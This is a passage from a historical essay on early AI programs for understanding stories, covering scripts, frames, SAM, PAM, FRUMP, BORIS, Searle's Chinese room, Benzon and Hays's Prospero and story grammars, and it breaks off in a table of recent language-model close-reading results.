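Yorick Wilks, a British researcher who was also at Stanford in the early 1970s, built a program that translated short passages of English into French. He used several times as many primitives as Schank, but he didn't expect them to capture a sentence's full meaning or to be the only correct set. He later compared them to the words a dictionary uses in its definitions, which are useful even though another dictionary might choose different ones.

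The program looked for the best available reading, even if that reading broke some of its rules. In "The policeman interrogated the crook", "crook" can mean a criminal or a shepherd's staff. The entry for "interrogate" recorded a preference for a human questioner and a human to be questioned. Reading "crook" as a criminal satisfied both preferences, while reading it as a staff satisfied only the first, so the program chose the criminal.

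The advantage shows in a sentence such as "My car drinks petrol." "Drink" prefers an animal as its subject and a liquid as its object, so this sentence meets only the second preference. Wilks's program accepted this reading because no other scored higher. Schank and Rieger's rules allowed only animate things to be actors, except with PROPEL, so a car could not INGEST anything. Similar uses of verbs are common in ordinary writing, where prices climb and theories collapse, and a reader has to interpret them.

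Wilks was also more sparing with inference. His program used common-sense rules only when preferences left a question open, as in "The soldiers fired at the women, and I saw several of them fall." Both soldiers and women can fall, but the French translation depends on which group "them" refers to. The program looked for the shortest chain of rules that would settle the question, found that people who are shot at may be hit and that people who are hit tend to fall, and chose the women. It made no further inferences, whereas MEMORY would also have inferred what the soldiers wanted, whether they had hands and how everyone had got there.

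Stopping early suits translation, which often needs only enough understanding to pick a word, but it suits reading less well because a question about the soldiers' motives may come later. Accepting a metaphor is also easier than interpreting it. Wilks's original program could accept a sentence about a car drinking petrol without recording that the speaker was probably complaining about how much fuel the car used. In 1978 he proposed that the program should look for an ordinary action that cars perform on petrol, such as using it, which required a stored description of what a typical car is and does.

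## Stories understood through frames and scripts

Rieger's program made every inference it could and Wilks's made as few as possible, but neither could determine in advance which facts would be needed to understand a story. Charniak had tackled this problem in his 1972 thesis on children's stories. He left aside translating English into an internal notation to concentrate on the reasoning.

In one of his examples, Janet and Penny are buying presents for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides on a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a top and will make her take it back. "It" refers to the new top, although the last top mentioned is the one Jack owns. To work this out, a reader needs to know that a present should please the person who receives it, that a child with one top may not want another, and that shops accept returns. The reader also knows that tops spin and that shops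 have doors, but these facts don't help.

Charniak's solution was to attach rules to topics. When a story mentioned a present, the program would activate its rules about presents, and each rule would wait for a particular kind of statement. He called these rules demons. One demon might wait for a statement that Jack already had such a toy, and the program would then conclude that the buyer may have to return the new one. The same rule identifies "it" as the new toy, since that is the one that came from the shop.

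Activating rules only when a story mentions their topic avoids irrelevant conclusions about doors, but even a short story touches on many topics. If a story mentions twenty topics and each activates fifty of these rules, called demons, a thousand are active when the program reads the next sentence. The program must also switch them off at the right time. Separate demons also do not record that the presents, the cake and the games all belong to one party. By 1975 Charniak was working on a system that grouped such facts.

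### Frames and scripts

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that most theories in AI and psychology built thought out of pieces that were too small and too loosely organised. He proposed a larger unit, the frame, a stored description of a typical object or situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. Its upper levels hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots, which a program fills from what it sees or reads. A slot can set conditions on what may fill it, and it usually has a default value that the program keeps until it finds evidence against it.

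Minsky also attached instructions to each frame on how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if that didn't happen. His frame for a birthday party had slots for clothes, games, decorations, food and a present, which had to please the host. Janet's top violates this condition. A program using the frame would find the condition in the slot for the present, without consulting rules about shops or toys in general.

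The memo described an approach and left much of the detail to others. In a later essay, *The Frame Idea*, Minsky recalled that most readers had complained that the memo was vague. He thought the level of detail had been about right, because if he had given more, other scientists might have tested his proposals and found them inadequate instead of contributing their own ideas. That helps explain the memo's influence, but it also means that the success or failure of any one program is weak evidence about frames in general.

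Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson made a more specific proposal in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), which introduced scripts for everyday situations and plans for novel ones. A script is a stored sequence of events in a familiar situation, such as eating in a restaurant or riding a bus. Their 1977 book developed both scripts and plans.

Schank and Abelson regarded their theory of scripts as a specialisation of Minsky's frames, and the two differ mainly in scope. A frame can describe something in which nothing happens, so a kitchen frame might list a stove, a sink and a table in no particular order. A script always describes events, most of which make the next one possible. In a restaurant, for example, the customer orders, so the cook prepares the food, and the waiter can then bring it. They also wrote these events in conceptual dependency, so that "walked into the diner"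 and "came in from the subway" could match the same event in a script.

### Soup in a restaurant

Consider a very short story: "Ann went to a restaurant. She ordered soup. She paid and went home." A simple restaurant script has these parts:

- **Roles:** customer, waiter, cook, cashier
- **Props:** table, menu, food, bill, money
- **Entry conditions:** the customer is hungry and has money
- **Results:** the customer is no longer hungry and has less money

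The program assigns Ann to the role of customer and matches each sentence to an event in one of the scenes. It then fills in the events between the matched ones.

| Scene | In the story | Filled in from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | Ann goes into the restaurant | She finds a table and sits down |
| Ordering | She orders soup | She reads the menu; the waiter takes her order to the cook; the cook prepares the soup |
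| Eating | Nothing | The waiter brings the soup; Ann eats it |
| Leaving | She pays and goes home | The waiter brings the bill |

The program can now answer yes to "Did Ann eat the soup?", although the story doesn't mention eating. It reaches this answer without the long chain of inferences Rieger's program would have needed, because the programmer has already chosen the conclusions that matter.

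If the second sentence were instead "She ordered soup for her sick brother," Ann probably didn't sit down at a table or eat the soup. A program that matches only the act of ordering will still conclude that she did both and is no longer hungry. The programmer can prevent this by adding a separate version of the script for takeaway food.

A story causes more trouble when its ending changes how the reader understands its beginning, as in "Ann went to a restaurant. She ordered soup. She put a thermometer in it, wrote down the temperature and asked to see the kitchen." Most readers will realise by the end that Ann is inspecting the place and revise their earlier assumptions, including that she was hungry. The first two sentences fit the restaurant script, so a program that keeps to it will give wrong answers about Ann's motives. To correct itself, the program would need a script for inspections,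 a way to judge that the thermometer is stronger evidence than the two ordinary sentences, and a way to withdraw conclusions it had already drawn.

### SAM and PAM

Richard Cullingford and others at Yale built SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, to test the theory. In 1975 it had three regular scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and a few smaller structures for unusual events such as falling ill. SAM translated each English sentence into conceptual dependency, looked for where it fit in a script and linked it to earlier events. Other parts of the system then produced a paraphrase, a summary or answers to questions.

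The longest story SAM had handled by then was nine sentences long. In it, John takes a bus to New York and talks to an old lady on the way. A thief picks his pocket on the subway. He eats lasagne at a restaurant, finds that he can't pay, and learns that he will have to wash dishes. SAM built a chain of 56 main events from the story, with 39 supporting conditions and inferences. It connected John's lack of money with the earlier theft, which showed real comprehension, since the story never states the connection. When SAM retold the story, it added that John had put a token in the turnstile and waited on the platform. Processing the story took about eight minutes on an otherwise idle computer.

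SAM also processed a much shorter story, in which John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves. Its paraphrase added that no waiter came to his table. That is a sensible guess, but John might equally have got mad at the prices or at seeing someone he disliked. SAM added the missing waiter because its programmers had written a path through the script in which a customer leaves after nobody takes his order. SAM sometimes marked a guess with "probably" when it answered questions, but the paraphrase stated this one as fact.

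Cullingford's group knew of other restrictions. All three scripts assumed a single main character, and SAM stored events in a single sequence, so it could not properly represent a cook making lasagne while a wine steward poured the wine.

Schank and Abelson used plans and goals for stories that follow no routine. A plan is a general way of reaching a goal, such as getting food or staying alive. Someone who wants an object that belongs to another person can ask for it, offer money, threaten the owner or steal it. Schank thought that goals give rise to plans, and that plans become scripts when people use them often enough.

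Robert Wilensky's program PAM, the Plan Applier Mechanism, worked from goals and plans. In one of its stories, John wants money, gets a gun and walks into a liquor store. He tells the owner he wants some money, and the owner hands it over. PAM could explain this roughly as follows:

1. John's goal is to have money.
2. Threatening someone is one way to get it, and a gun makes a threat effective.
3. John's request to the owner, made with a gun, is therefore a threat.
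4. The owner wants to stay alive, so he gives up the money.

By reasoning about the two men's goals, without a stored sequence for robberies, PAM could retell the story from John's point of view and include a threat to shoot that the original never mentions.

Knowing a character's goals can also help a program interpret ambiguous words. DeJong (1979), in *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, describes a story in which John has a copy of *Crime and Punishment* and Bill wants it very much. The next sentence is "He took it." In other settings these words could be about medicine, a chess piece or advice. PAM would already predict that Bill will try to get the book, so a program that passed this prediction to its parser could choose the right meaning.

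But a character's goal is harder to recognise than a setting such as a restaurant. Someone who walks into a liquor store with a gun may be a security guard rather than a robber. PAM's story makes the task much easier by stating at the start that John wants money, whereas stories written for adults often leave readers to infer motives. If a program attributes the wrong goal to a character, it will misread what the character does afterwards. DeJong, who worked alongside Wilensky at Yale, judged PAM's method promising but not nearly robust enough for ordinary news stories.

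### FRUMP and the news wire

DeJong wrote that most of the programs before his own could process few inputs beyond the examples their builders had designed them for, and that some worked on only one or two sentences. The builders would then claim or imply that a practical system only needed more vocabulary and perhaps more knowledge of the world. Nobody had ever extended one of these programs that far. DeJong concluded that the difficulty was theoretical and that more labour alone would not remove it. He was one of Schank's own students and was writing in 1979, so this is strong evidence that people in the field could see why confident forecasts were going wrong.

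His own program, FRUMP, read stories directly from the United Press International (UPI) news wire, including many that neither he nor his colleagues had seen beforehand. This was a much harder test than SAM's. To make it possible, DeJong had FRUMP skim, using "sketchy scripts" that held only the most important events in a type of news story. It ignored most of the rest of the text.

Once FRUMP had chosen a script, one part of the program predicted what the story might report, and another looked for evidence in the text or by inference. In a story about fighting between Israel and Syria, for example, the script predicts that one side will shoot at the other. FRUMP can therefore take "fired" to mean shooting, not dismissing an employee or baking pottery. The script also predicts that one of the two countries or an ally did the shooting, so the program has only a few possibilities to check.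 In DeJong's printed examples, FRUMP needed roughly three to eight seconds of computer time per story. It could produce summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

Some of its errors were spectacular:

| News story | FRUMP's summary | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pantyhose had "killed" the business of the girdle designer Paula Blatt | Blatt had been killed | FRUMP could not interpret the words between "killed" and her name |
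| A bomb exploded in Jerusalem as Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty | Egypt and Israel had agreed to a treaty | It had a script for treaties but none for bombings |
| Arab states pledged money to help Idi Amin of Uganda fight an invasion from Tanzania | Amin had sent troops into Tanzania | "Pledged" was not in the dictionary |
| The United States was ready to resume diplomatic relations with Iraq | The two countries had established diplomatic ties | It treated an offer as an accomplished fact |

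After the errors about Jerusalem and Amin, DeJong added the missing script and vocabulary and ran the same stories again. FRUMP then identified the explosion and the offer of aid. The rerun showed that FRUMP could use the additions, but not how it would handle another story with an unfamiliar word or event.

DeJong presented the Iraq story as a success because FRUMP had used a whole phrase, rather than a single word, to find the right script. But FRUMP got the main fact wrong. The article said only that Washington was ready to restore relations and that earlier talks had broken down several times. The two countries did not restore relations until 1984.

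The story about the girdle designer worried DeJong more. Adding a script would not help, because nobody would think to write one for an elderly inventor hoping that girdles come back into fashion. A full grammatical analysis would show that the business, not Blatt, was the object of "killed". DeJong rejected that remedy because his design depended on letting expectations guide the reading. He hoped that a program like PAM would one day supply better expectations. He may have dismissed grammar too quickly, since it would have kept FRUMP from reporting that Blatt had died. But it would not have produced a good summary, because FRUMP still could not have identified what the story was about.

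According to a popular anecdote, FRUMP read that a pope's death had shaken the world and reported an earthquake. This could have happened, since two popes died in 1978, while FRUMP was under development, but the story usually circulates without a reference and is safer treated as folklore. Blatt's supposed death is a documented error of the same kind, in which the program took a metaphor literally because the literal sense fitted one of its scripts.

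How much such errors matter depends on what the summaries are for. When the US surgeon general spent three hours with Cuba's health minister, FRUMP's summary was that the United States had met with Cuba. DeJong conceded that this was superficial but called it adequate. He hoped to predict crises by using FRUMP to count friendly and hostile acts between countries, and for that he only needed to know that a meeting took place. For the same purpose, turning aid for Amin into an invasion by Amin is a very serious mistake, because it counts a friendly act as a hostile one.

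### The trouble with adding more scripts

Every program of this kind must first choose a script. FRUMP could do this in three ways. A word could name the situation directly; a script already in use could lead to another, as a crime leads to an arrest; or the program could build a concept from several words, as it did with the resumption of relations. DeJong wanted a method that would not slow down much as the number of scripts grew, but the program also had to choose the right script. The Jerusalem story mentions both a bombing and a treaty, and a program with scripts for both still has to determine which is the news and which is background.

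Scripts also interact. In their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson describe John eating in the dining car of a train when the train stops short and his soup spills. The soup belongs to the restaurant script and the sudden stop to the train script. A reader connects the two by knowing how liquids behave in a moving bowl. Neither script contains that knowledge, which would be just as useful for understanding a story about a waiter on a ship.

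Programmers could prepare for some surprises. SAM's restaurant script had one path for a customer who finds that he can't pay and another for one who must wait for a table. But these paths cover only the problems that programmers thought of. If a guest at the next table faints, readers know that the other diners may stop eating, that someone may call an ambulance, and that nobody will care much about the bill for a while. A programmer could add paths for fainting, fires and marriage proposals, but readers seem to understand such events from general knowledge about people, which also applies on buses and in dentists' waiting rooms.

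Scripts also took a lot of writing. SAM's restaurant script took up about 64,000 characters of text, even though it had only one main character and no separate version for fast food or expensive restaurants. Bower et al. (1979), in a psychological study of scripts, say that Schank and Abelson's proposal covered hundreds of stereotyped situations. Three hundred scripts of that size would come to 19 million characters, between three and four times the length of Shakespeare's works. Twenty such scripts, stored as text, would have filled the memory that a PDP-10 program could address.

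A well-funded project with better computers could have handled the number of scripts. But with more scripts, a program would also have had more wrong ones to choose from and more combinations to reconcile. DeJong's sketchy scripts took less work because they left things out, and FRUMP's summaries were thin as a result.

### Schank gives up the dentist script

By 1980 Schank had concluded that people do not store scripts in the form he had proposed. His main evidence came from experiments by Bower et al. in which readers confused stories about visiting the dentist with stories about visiting the doctor. This is hard to explain if memory holds one complete script for dentists and another for doctors. A single script for all health care would explain it, but Schank thought people might equally confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's, which such a script would not explain.

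Schank proposed that people assemble a dentist script when they need it, from parts shared with other situations, rather than keeping a complete one in memory. He called the shared structures memory organisation packets, or MOPs. One of them covers visits to any professional's office: going there, sitting in the waiting room, entering the inner office, getting help, leaving and receiving a bill. Knowledge specific to dentists, such as drills and X-rays, supplies the details of the help.

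Sharing scenes reduces repetition. Ten professions with six scenes each need sixty descriptions if every profession has its own script, but only fifteen if they share every scene except the one in which the professional provides the help. The theory also explains why people confuse similar experiences. Someone who finds holes in a magazine at the dentist's stores the event under waiting rooms, and so may later forget which waiting room it was.

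Schank also wanted memory to change with experience. In his example, a customer enters a restaurant where people pay before they eat and is reminded of Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant with the same practice. The customer then uses the earlier visit to predict what will happen next. On this account, understanding something means finding the closest earlier experience and noticing how the new one differs. An unexpected event becomes something to learn from, whereas in SAM it was a nuisance that the programmer had to provide for. Schank expanded the theory in his book *Dynamic Memory* (1982), adding structures for similarities between quite different settings, such as the similarities that make *West Side Story* remind people of *Romeo and Juliet*.

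These improved on scripts but did not solve Charniak's original problem. Schank noted that a person might remember Burger King for its red and yellow uniforms, for tasteless food that children love, or for letting customers choose what goes on the burger. The feature a person notices determines what will later remind them of Burger King. A program therefore has to pick out the important features of an event before it knows which ones will matter. Michael Lebowitz's program IPP, also from Yale, formed generalisations from news stories about terrorism, but Lebowitz had chosen the categories it used.

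### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle raised a different objection to these programs. His article "Minds, Brains, and Programs" disputed the claim that a program able to answer questions about a story would literally understand it, and would explain how people understand it. He called this claim "strong AI" and had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Schank's work was his main example, though he thought the argument applied equally to SHRDLU and to any other program. He described a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer that he did not. SAM could answer questions about a very similar story.

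He imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read: a script, a story and some questions. He has a rule book in English that tells him which symbols to pass back in response to which others, purely by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their form.
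2. The man in the room does everything that such a computer does.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. If running the right program were enough for understanding, the man would understand Chinese.
5. So running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

Searle attributed the best-known objection, the systems reply, to people at Berkeley. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one component of a whole system that does, along with the rule book and the sheets of paper. Similarly, no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. The systems reply is an objection to the fourth step.

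Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what a single symbol meant. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head would then hold two systems, the memorised program and his own mind, and that the program could not share its understanding of Chinese with his mind. Searle found this absurd. But the man's failure to find any understanding of Chinese in himself does not prove that a process he carries out has none, so Searle's answer depends heavily on the intuition that the systems reply disputes.

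The robot reply, which Searle attributed to Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. The computer's symbol for a hamburger would then have some connection with hamburgers, because the robot could see them and pick them up. SAM's symbol was connected only with other symbols, much like the table of blocks in Fodor's criticism of SHRDLU. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would not know they came from a camera. He also pointed out that the reply gives up part of the original claim, since it implies that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. This second point is stronger, because the first again relies on the assumption that if the man doesn't understand, nothing does.

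Replying in the same journal, Schank agreed that none of his group's programs truly understood yet, but he disputed the claim that no program ever could.

Searle's argument does not bear on forecasts of what reading machines would be able to do, because he granted from the start that the answers could be perfect. His conclusion would stand even if a machine could pass any examination on *Hamlet*. The argument also cannot explain why FRUMP announced Paula Blatt's death, because it assumes a rule book that can handle any question about any story, and nobody at Yale could write one that covered restaurants.

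Searle's argument does bear on the word "understand", which researchers used in several ways. Meyer had defined it as the ability to answer questions about a story, and the man in the room has that ability in Chinese. DeJong defined understanding a text as creating an unambiguous representation of its meaning that is free of the original words and includes the events and causes the text implies. Researchers can test a program against either definition without settling the dispute with Searle. He asked whether the program would also grasp what the symbols mean, and few of the forecasters had said whether their predictions included that.

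## Computers as readers of literature

The Yale programs read stories whose literal meaning anyone could check. In 1976 William Benzon and David Hays imagined a program that would read Shakespeare, whose plays and poems critics have argued over for centuries. Minsky denied making a similar forecast that *Life* attributed to him, but Benzon and Hays published their idea in a journal, and Benzon has returned to it several times since.

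### Prospero

Hays had headed machine translation at the RAND Corporation before founding the linguistics department at Buffalo in 1969. When the journal *Computers and the Humanities* invited him to review recent work in computational linguistics, he asked Benzon to draft the article. Benzon was a graduate student in English who worked part-time writing abstracts of technical literature for a journal Hays edited.

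They ended the review by describing an imaginary system that could "read all of Shakespeare", which they named Prospero after the magician in *The Tempest*. In *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine*, Benzon explains that he expected such a system to simulate a human mind and to store a trace of its operations as it read, which a scholar could then study. For instance, a critic might ask at which line of *Othello* the program began to treat Iago as untrustworthy, and which inferences led to the change. In the review, they were less sure that Prospero could write, and asked what it would take "to write a play as good as Shakespeare's worst".

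The article gave no date for any of this. It noted that fifteen years earlier one group had promised practical machine translation and another a computer that played high-quality chess, and that neither was yet close. It argued that literary scholars could wait. A company needs a working machine before it can sell machine translations, but scholars could use Prospero as a "distant beacon" to decide which problems to work on next.

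Benzon's private forecast of twenty years is known only from his later recollections. In *The Prospero Project* (2014) he admitted that he couldn't quite remember how he had thought about such things in the 1970s, so the number may be approximate. But he had little reason to invent a forecast that makes him look foolish. He wrote that Hays "knew better" than to set a date.

This makes published forecasts harder to use as evidence of what researchers believed. Cautious researchers may often have published no forecast, but in this case an optimist's forecast went unpublished because his co-author was cautious.

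### Defining charity with a story

Benzon and Hays theorized that Prospero might represent what it read as a semantic network with an unusual way of handling abstract words. In 1973 Hays had proposed that abstract concepts get their meaning from stories. Benzon explains the idea in *Gavin 1.2* (2018) with a network in two parts. The lower part resembles a dictionary and contains links such as "a dog is a kind of animal". The upper part resembles an encyclopedia and holds events, each tied to a time and place.

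A programmer can describe a dog by its parts and behaviour, but charity has no parts. Hays therefore linked the word to a whole pattern of events:

1. One person does something good for another.
2. The second person needs it.
3. The first person does not do it for a reward.

Any story with this pattern contains an act of charity, whether the gift is a coat or an afternoon's work. Hays called the link from the word to the pattern metalingual, borrowing the linguist Roman Jakobson's term for language about language. His student Brian Phillips used the same device in *A Model for Knowledge and Its Application to Discourse Analysis* (1979), where a special link connects a concept with the story that defines it.

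Patterns can also contain other patterns. "Reward" is abstract too, so it needs its own story, in which somebody receives a benefit because of something they did. The pattern for "hypocrisy" might then include the one for charity, with somebody presenting a gift as charity while hoping to profit from it. Benzon and Hays thought that understanding was partly finding patterns within patterns until one fitted everything.

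The method handles words such as "insult", which name no particular action, better than conceptual dependency does. But a program still has to decide whether a pattern fits, which is difficult. In the first scene of *King Lear*, the king divides his kingdom among his daughters, which looks generous. But he first asks each to say how much she loves him, and disinherits Cordelia when she won't flatter him. A program could rule out charity only by recognising a speech of love as a kind of payment, and no one in the scene describes it that way.

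Phillips tested the approach on accounts of drownings, most of which he had collected from students. His program searched for tragedy, which he defined as someone doing a "good act that results in his death". It found the pattern in a *New York Times* report about a man who drowned after rescuing his son, but not in a story about a driver who took a wrong turn into a river. The program had no parser, so Phillips had to put every story into network form first. It also depended on hand-coded facts, for example that a driver is inside the car and falls when the car falls.

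Phillips's definition fits newspaper reports of drownings but not Shakespeare's tragedies. Macbeth dies because he murdered a king, so the program would not have classed his story as a tragedy.

### Fourteen lines and eleven diagrams

As the central example of his 1978 dissertation, Benzon applied the theory to Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, a poem about lust that begins "Th' expense of spirit in a waste of shame". He did the analysis on paper and never intended to turn it into a running program.

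His network contains a short story with three stages. A man desires someone, has sex and feels shame, and then the sequence begins again. Benzon treated the poem as a path that runs back and forth along these stages:

| Words in the sonnet | Stages, in the order the words reach them |
|---|---|
| "not to trust" | Desire |
| "Enjoyed no sooner but despisèd straight" | Sex, shame |
| "Past reason hunted", "no sooner had", "Past reason hated" | Desire, sex, shame |
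| "Had, having, and in quest to have" | Shame, sex, desire |

The last line in the table runs through the story backwards. A reader can follow it because the earlier lines have made the forward order familiar, an effect that a paraphrase would miss.

The sonnet also compares lust to bait that drives an animal mad. In Benzon's network, the animal follows a matching sequence of seeing the bait, swallowing it and going mad. In the closing couplet, all the world knows "this" but nobody knows how to avoid it. "This" refers to the whole cycle, so Benzon connected the word to the cycle with the same kind of link he used between "charity" and its pattern.

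Drawing semantic networks by hand was slow. In *ChatGPT tries to create a semantic network model for Shakespeare’s Sonnet 129* (2025), Benzon recalls covering thirty, forty or more sheets of paper before he settled on the eleven diagrams he published. At eleven diagrams for fourteen lines, Shakespeare's 100,000 or so lines would need nearly 80,000 diagrams. The true number would be much lower, because a diagram of shame, for example, would serve for many passages, but somebody would still have to draw thousands and check that they were consistent.

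Benzon eventually decided that Prospero faced a more fundamental problem than the amount of work. In *The Prospero Project* he wrote that he had once assumed "if we could do language, we could do Prospero." He came to think that a play draws on nearly everything it means to be human, and that Prospero would have to simulate more or less the whole mind. To follow Othello's jealousy, for instance, a reader uses knowledge of marriage, rank, soldiers' loyalty and what it is like to suspect someone.

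That argument is persuasive about Prospero as Benzon defined it, because a program that explains how people read has to work somewhat as people do. It is less persuasive about what any machine needs to discuss a play, because language models do that after training mostly on text. Benzon also saw that a simulated reader has to be a particular reader, a problem that more knowledge would not solve. He suggested that Prospero should simulate the controversies among critics as well.

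### A grammar for stories

Meanwhile, psychologists were looking for a structure that all simple stories share. In *Notes on a schema for stories*, Rumelhart (1975) proposed a story grammar, a set of rules that divide a story into parts as an ordinary grammar divides a sentence into phrases. He also gave preliminary rules for summarizing stories.

*Toward a Knowledge Representation for Simple Narratives* (Lang and Goldman, 1992) reproduces his eleven rules. Seven are enough for this story: "Ann lived by a river. Her hat fell into the water. She wanted it back. She pulled it out with a branch."

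1. Story → Setting + Episode
2. Setting → State ("Ann lived by a river")
3. Episode → Event + Reaction
4. Event → Change of state ("Her hat fell into the water")
5. Reaction → Internal response + Overt response
6. Internal response → Desire ("She wanted it back")
7. Overt response → Action ("She pulled it out with a branch")

Most of the rules also state how the parts are related. The setting allows the episode to happen, the event initiates the reaction, and the desire motivates the action. An event can itself be a whole episode, so the grammar can fit one story inside another. Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson published a similar grammar in 1977. They limited each episode to one protagonist but let it lead to an episode with a different protagonist. Several researchers found in experiments that people's memory for simple stories fitted such structures.

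Two years later John Black and Robert Wilensky, who had written PAM, attacked the whole approach in *An evaluation of story grammars* (1979). They objected first to the form of the rules. Nearly all the proposed grammars were context-free, which means that each rule applies to a part of the story regardless of what surrounds it. Such rules work well when every part is an unbroken stretch of text, but *King Lear* alternates between Lear's family and Gloucester's, and each plot affects the other. Black and Wilensky argued that stories need unrestricted rules, which can rewrite any string of symbols as any other. However, unrestricted rules can describe anything a computer can generate, so we learn very little about stories from knowing that they have a grammar of this type.

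Their other main objection was that a story needs a point, something that makes it worth telling. "Ann lived in a flat. The milk ran out. She wanted some more. She bought some." This story has the same derivation as the one about the hat, but few people would bother to tell it. Wilensky (1983), in *Story grammars versus story points*, proposed a theory of such points as an alternative to story grammars and was building it into a program for understanding stories.

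Alan Frisch and Donald Perlis answered the formal objection in *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981). They accused Black and Wilensky of misstating a result about formal languages, misapplying the theory to stories and relying on doubtful comparisons with English grammar. Lang and Goldman later complained that Black and Wilensky had not considered the experiments on memory. They added that the two sides had different kinds of stories in mind. Rumelhart's grammar was for simple folk tales, whose villains are often little more than obstacles, whereas Black and Wilensky used modern stories in which characters with their own goals compete.

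These replies justify story grammars as a rough description of folk tales, but they don't make the grammars much use to a reading machine. A program can look up "hat" to find that it is a noun, but it has to infer that "She pulled it out with a branch" is a reaction. To do that, it must already have worked out that a branch can reach a floating hat and that Ann is using the branch to get what she wants. Applying the grammar therefore requires the same inferences that were difficult for SAM and PAM. Even Lang and Goldman, who wanted to revive story grammars, conceded that the categories ruled out too little and that the relations were vague.

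### Plot units and BORIS

Wendy Lehnert, who worked with Schank at Yale, tried to describe a plot by what happens to each character. In 1981 she introduced plot units, small patterns built from good events, bad events and mental states such as wanting something. In the story about the hat, losing it is a bad event that leads Ann to want it back, a pairing Lehnert called a problem. Ann's wish then leads to a good event, and that pair is a success. The good event also undoes the bad one, and those two events form a resolution.

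Larger units, such as retaliation, connect the states of two characters. To summarise a story, Lehnert looked for the unit that overlapped with the most others and built the summary around it. This is a sensible measure of importance, whatever the story is about. But Lehnert's published analyses depended heavily on people to decide which events were good or bad for which characters. In 2010 Amit Goyal, Ellen Riloff and Hal Daumé tried to extract plot units automatically from Aesop's fables, and their program still made many mistakes.

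Michael Dyer built BORIS, also at Yale, to understand a few stories in great depth. Its best-known story is about a page long. Paul's wife wants a divorce, and he writes to Richard, an old friend who is a lawyer. On his way to meet Paul for lunch, Richard nearly runs over an old man. Upset, Richard has several drinks and spills coffee on Paul. He drives Paul home to change, and they find Paul's wife in bed with another man, which should help Paul in court.

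BORIS could answer questions about why these things happened. It had to combine knowledge about driving, emotions, meals and friendship to connect the spilled coffee with the drinking, and the drinking with the near accident, whereas SAM had mostly followed one script at a time. Dyer also gave BORIS patterns for common ways that plans fail. Many of these patterns matched proverbs, and one covered people who take precautions only after the damage is done. Like Hays's definition of charity, each pattern described the structure of a story regardless of its subject.

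The title of Dyer's 1983 book about BORIS, *In-Depth Understanding*, is fair for the few stories the program handled. But Dyer and his colleagues had supplied the knowledge those stories required, and they did not show how BORIS would do on a story written by someone outside the project. In 1979, DeJong had made the same complaint about earlier programs. BORIS was an advance in combining different kinds of knowledge, but it gave almost no grounds for predicting when a machine would read a novel.

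### What literary critics objected to

Literary critics had reasons to doubt that computers could read literature, even if the programs improved. In 1947, Cleanth Brooks argued against what he called the heresy of paraphrase, the belief that a poem's meaning can be stated equally well in other words. Schank's canonical form, which drops the wording of a sentence, reflects the opposite view. Dropping the wording is useful for answering questions about a robbery, but it discards much of what a critic studies in a poem.

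In the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, "spirit" can mean semen, in which case the line describes a sexual act. It can also mean the vital powers through which, in Elizabethan psychology, the soul controlled the body, in which case the line describes a man losing control of himself. A translation program has to choose one meaning, as it does for "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence, but a reader of the sonnet should keep both. Programmers in the 1970s could have stored both readings, but their programs had no way to tell a deliberate pun from an ordinary ambiguity.

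Stanley Fish raised a different objection in 1973, in an attack on stylistics, which studies literature through its measurable linguistic features. *If You Count It, They Will Come* (Fish, 2019) repeats his main example. A scholar had found that Jonathan Swift used long series of phrases more than other writers, and concluded that Swift had "a fertile and well-stocked mind". Fish replied that one could equally conclude from the same count that Swift was anal-retentive or disliked bringing things to a close. He thought no rule leads from the count to the interpretation, so a critic who starts only from data can go "anywhere at all".

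Fish had already demonstrated how much readers contribute. In 1971, while teaching at Buffalo, he left a list of linguists' surnames on the blackboard and told his next class, which was studying religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it easily, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Rosenbaum", German for rose tree, with the Virgin Mary. In his 1980 book *Is There a Text in This Class?*, Fish concluded that readers find meanings by applying the habits of a community they belong to.

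Fish's argument about Swift works well against simple counting. Prospero would have been harder to dismiss, because Benzon and Hays wanted to simulate a reader rather than deduce a play's meaning from its word frequencies. A programmer could in principle give that simulated reader the habits of Fish's students. Fish's point then applies to the programmer's choices. A programmer who decides that charity excludes any thought of reward has already made an interpretation, and the program will apply it to every play it reads.

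Fish also distrusted scholars who asked for more time. Digital humanists, who study texts with computers, said that new techniques take time to produce results, and he noticed that the stylisticians of the 1970s had defended themselves the same way. Benzon and Hays had made a similar plea when they described Prospero as a distant beacon. A goal with no date can guide good research, as it did for Benzon, but researchers can't use it to decide when to give up.

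### Language models and close reading

Current language models can discuss any Shakespeare play, answer questions about its characters and suggest several readings of a line. Some accept about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which is close to the length of everything Shakespeare wrote. But the models' training data also includes his plays and centuries of commentary on them, so a good answer about *Hamlet* may repeat what critics have said.

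Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *KRISTEVA*, tested close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage's language produces its meaning. They collected 49 exam essays from an introductory university course on classical literature, dropped those with low marks, and turned the rest into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask for a stylistic feature, such as a metaphor, or its location. Others ask what effect the feature has, which historical or cultural context matters, and how the two are connected. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered part of the set. The table gives percentages of correct answers for some of the eleven tasks:

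| Task | Best of 19 models | Average of the readers | Best reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of feature | 49.3 | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| Find where it occurs | 98.6 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
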